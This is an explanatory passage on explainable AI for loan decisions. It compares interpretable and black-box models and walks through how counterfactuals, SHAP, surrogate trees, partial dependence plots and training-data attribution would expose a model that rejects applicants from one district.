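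The main reply is that transparent models can be less accurate. Belle and Papantonis expect them to perform worse in many cases, and in their story Jane's transparent models do. They mention Rudin's criticism of this assumption but keep the assumption for simplicity. The evidence from cancer imaging was mixed, so neither side is right about every problem. A lender can find out which kind of model is more accurate on its own data by training both and comparing them.

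Speith partially defends post-hoc methods by arguing that those using a model's internals should be more faithful, but the failure of guided backpropagation shows that this isn't guaranteed. Counterfactuals are easier to defend because the lender can run the altered application through the model and confirm that the decision changes. A counterfactual can therefore be exactly right even when the model is a black box. But it describes only one alternative, and the model may still make other decisions for unacceptable reasons.

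An interpretable type of model can also be unreadable in practice. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026, first published in a journal in 2018) gives the example of a decision tree that has to learn the boundary $y=x$. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income exceeds their debt. A tree that splits on one feature at a time can only approximate this rule with steps. If incomes and debts were spread evenly over the same range, a tree with 25 income bands and a debt limit for each would get 99% of decisions right. Anyone could trace a decision through that tree, but few readers would guess the simple rule behind it.

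An interpretable model doesn't help an applicant who isn't allowed to see it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* counts secret models as black boxes for this reason. The ruling in C-203/22 suggests that even publishing the lender's model might not give a customer a sufficient explanation.

Rudin's argument is most convincing for decisions based on a modest number of meaningful facts, as in lending. Belle and Papantonis also recommend trying a transparent model first when explainability is essential, so in practice they and Rudin disagree about how often that will be enough. The argument is weaker for a network that analyzes scans, because single pixels mean little to people and an interpretable model first needs concepts or prototypes.

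### One lender and three people

Suppose the lender has tried an interpretable model and still prefers a black box. The black box applies the two familiar tests, steady income and low debt, but nobody has noticed that it also rejects everyone from one district, where 4% of applicants live. The four combinations of income and debt are equally common everywhere.

| | Refused applicant | Auditor | Developer |
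|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What would have got me the loan? | Does the model reject people because of where they live? | Why does the model reject this district? |
| Scope | Local | Global, with results for each district | One group of decisions |
| Access | None, so the lender must run the method | Can submit applications and see the decisions | The model, the training data and the means to retrain |
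| Families that remain | Counterfactuals | Response plots, counterfactuals, surrogates | Feature attribution, then training-data attribution |
| Check before use | Run the suggested application and every smaller change | Change only the district in strong applications | Correct the suspect loans and retrain |

The refused applicant lives elsewhere and fails both the income and debt tests. Neither attribution nor an anchor would reliably show that both income and debt have to change, so the lender needs the counterfactual, "steady income and low debt". Before sending it, the lender should check that both changes together lead to approval, that neither change alone does, and that the applicant could realistically make both.

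An applicant from the rejected district would get a different result. Software that offers advice might treat a home address as fixed, and it would then find no successful application. The lender should investigate an empty result, because the model may be rejecting people for something they can't reasonably change.

The auditor's question falls under "How does the model work overall?" in the guide by Liao and colleagues, but the methods listed there differ greatly in how well they would reveal the problem. A surrogate tree that uses only income and debt would match the model's output for 99% of applicants, compared with 76% for a constant guess of "reject". It would be wrong about the remaining 1%, who are all the qualified people in the district. Average SHAP values would also be misleading, at 0.24 each for income and debt but only 0.02 for district, because few people live there. A partial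 dependence plot of district would make the problem obvious, with an average output of 0 in that district and 0.25 everywhere else.

The auditor can confirm this with pairs of applications that differ only in district. The applications should be strong, since three quarters of ordinary ones would fail on income or debt anyway. This test would miss a model that relied on a stand-in for the district, such as the name of a local employer, so the auditor should also compare approval rates for equally qualified people in different districts.

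SHAP is a good place for the developer to start. When a qualified applicant from the district is rejected for no apparent reason, scores of +0.16 for income, +0.16 for debt and −0.56 for district immediately show that the district is the likely cause. The developer could find this just as quickly by changing the district and running the application again, but would have to suspect the district first.

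Neither step explains where the rule came from. For that, the developer can use training-data attribution to look for the old loans that contributed most to the rejection. Suppose it identifies 60 loans from one branch, which a clerk mistakenly recorded as defaults. Because scores for single loans can miss the effect of a group, the developer should also compare default rates by district in the original data. The decisive check is to correct all 60 records, retrain the model several times from different random starting points, and see whether qualified applicants from the district now get approved. Changing 60 randomly chosen loans in the same way would show whether any edit of that size has a similar effect. After adopting the corrected model, the lender needs to rerun the counterfactuals it has already sent to applicants, because some of that advice may no longer work.
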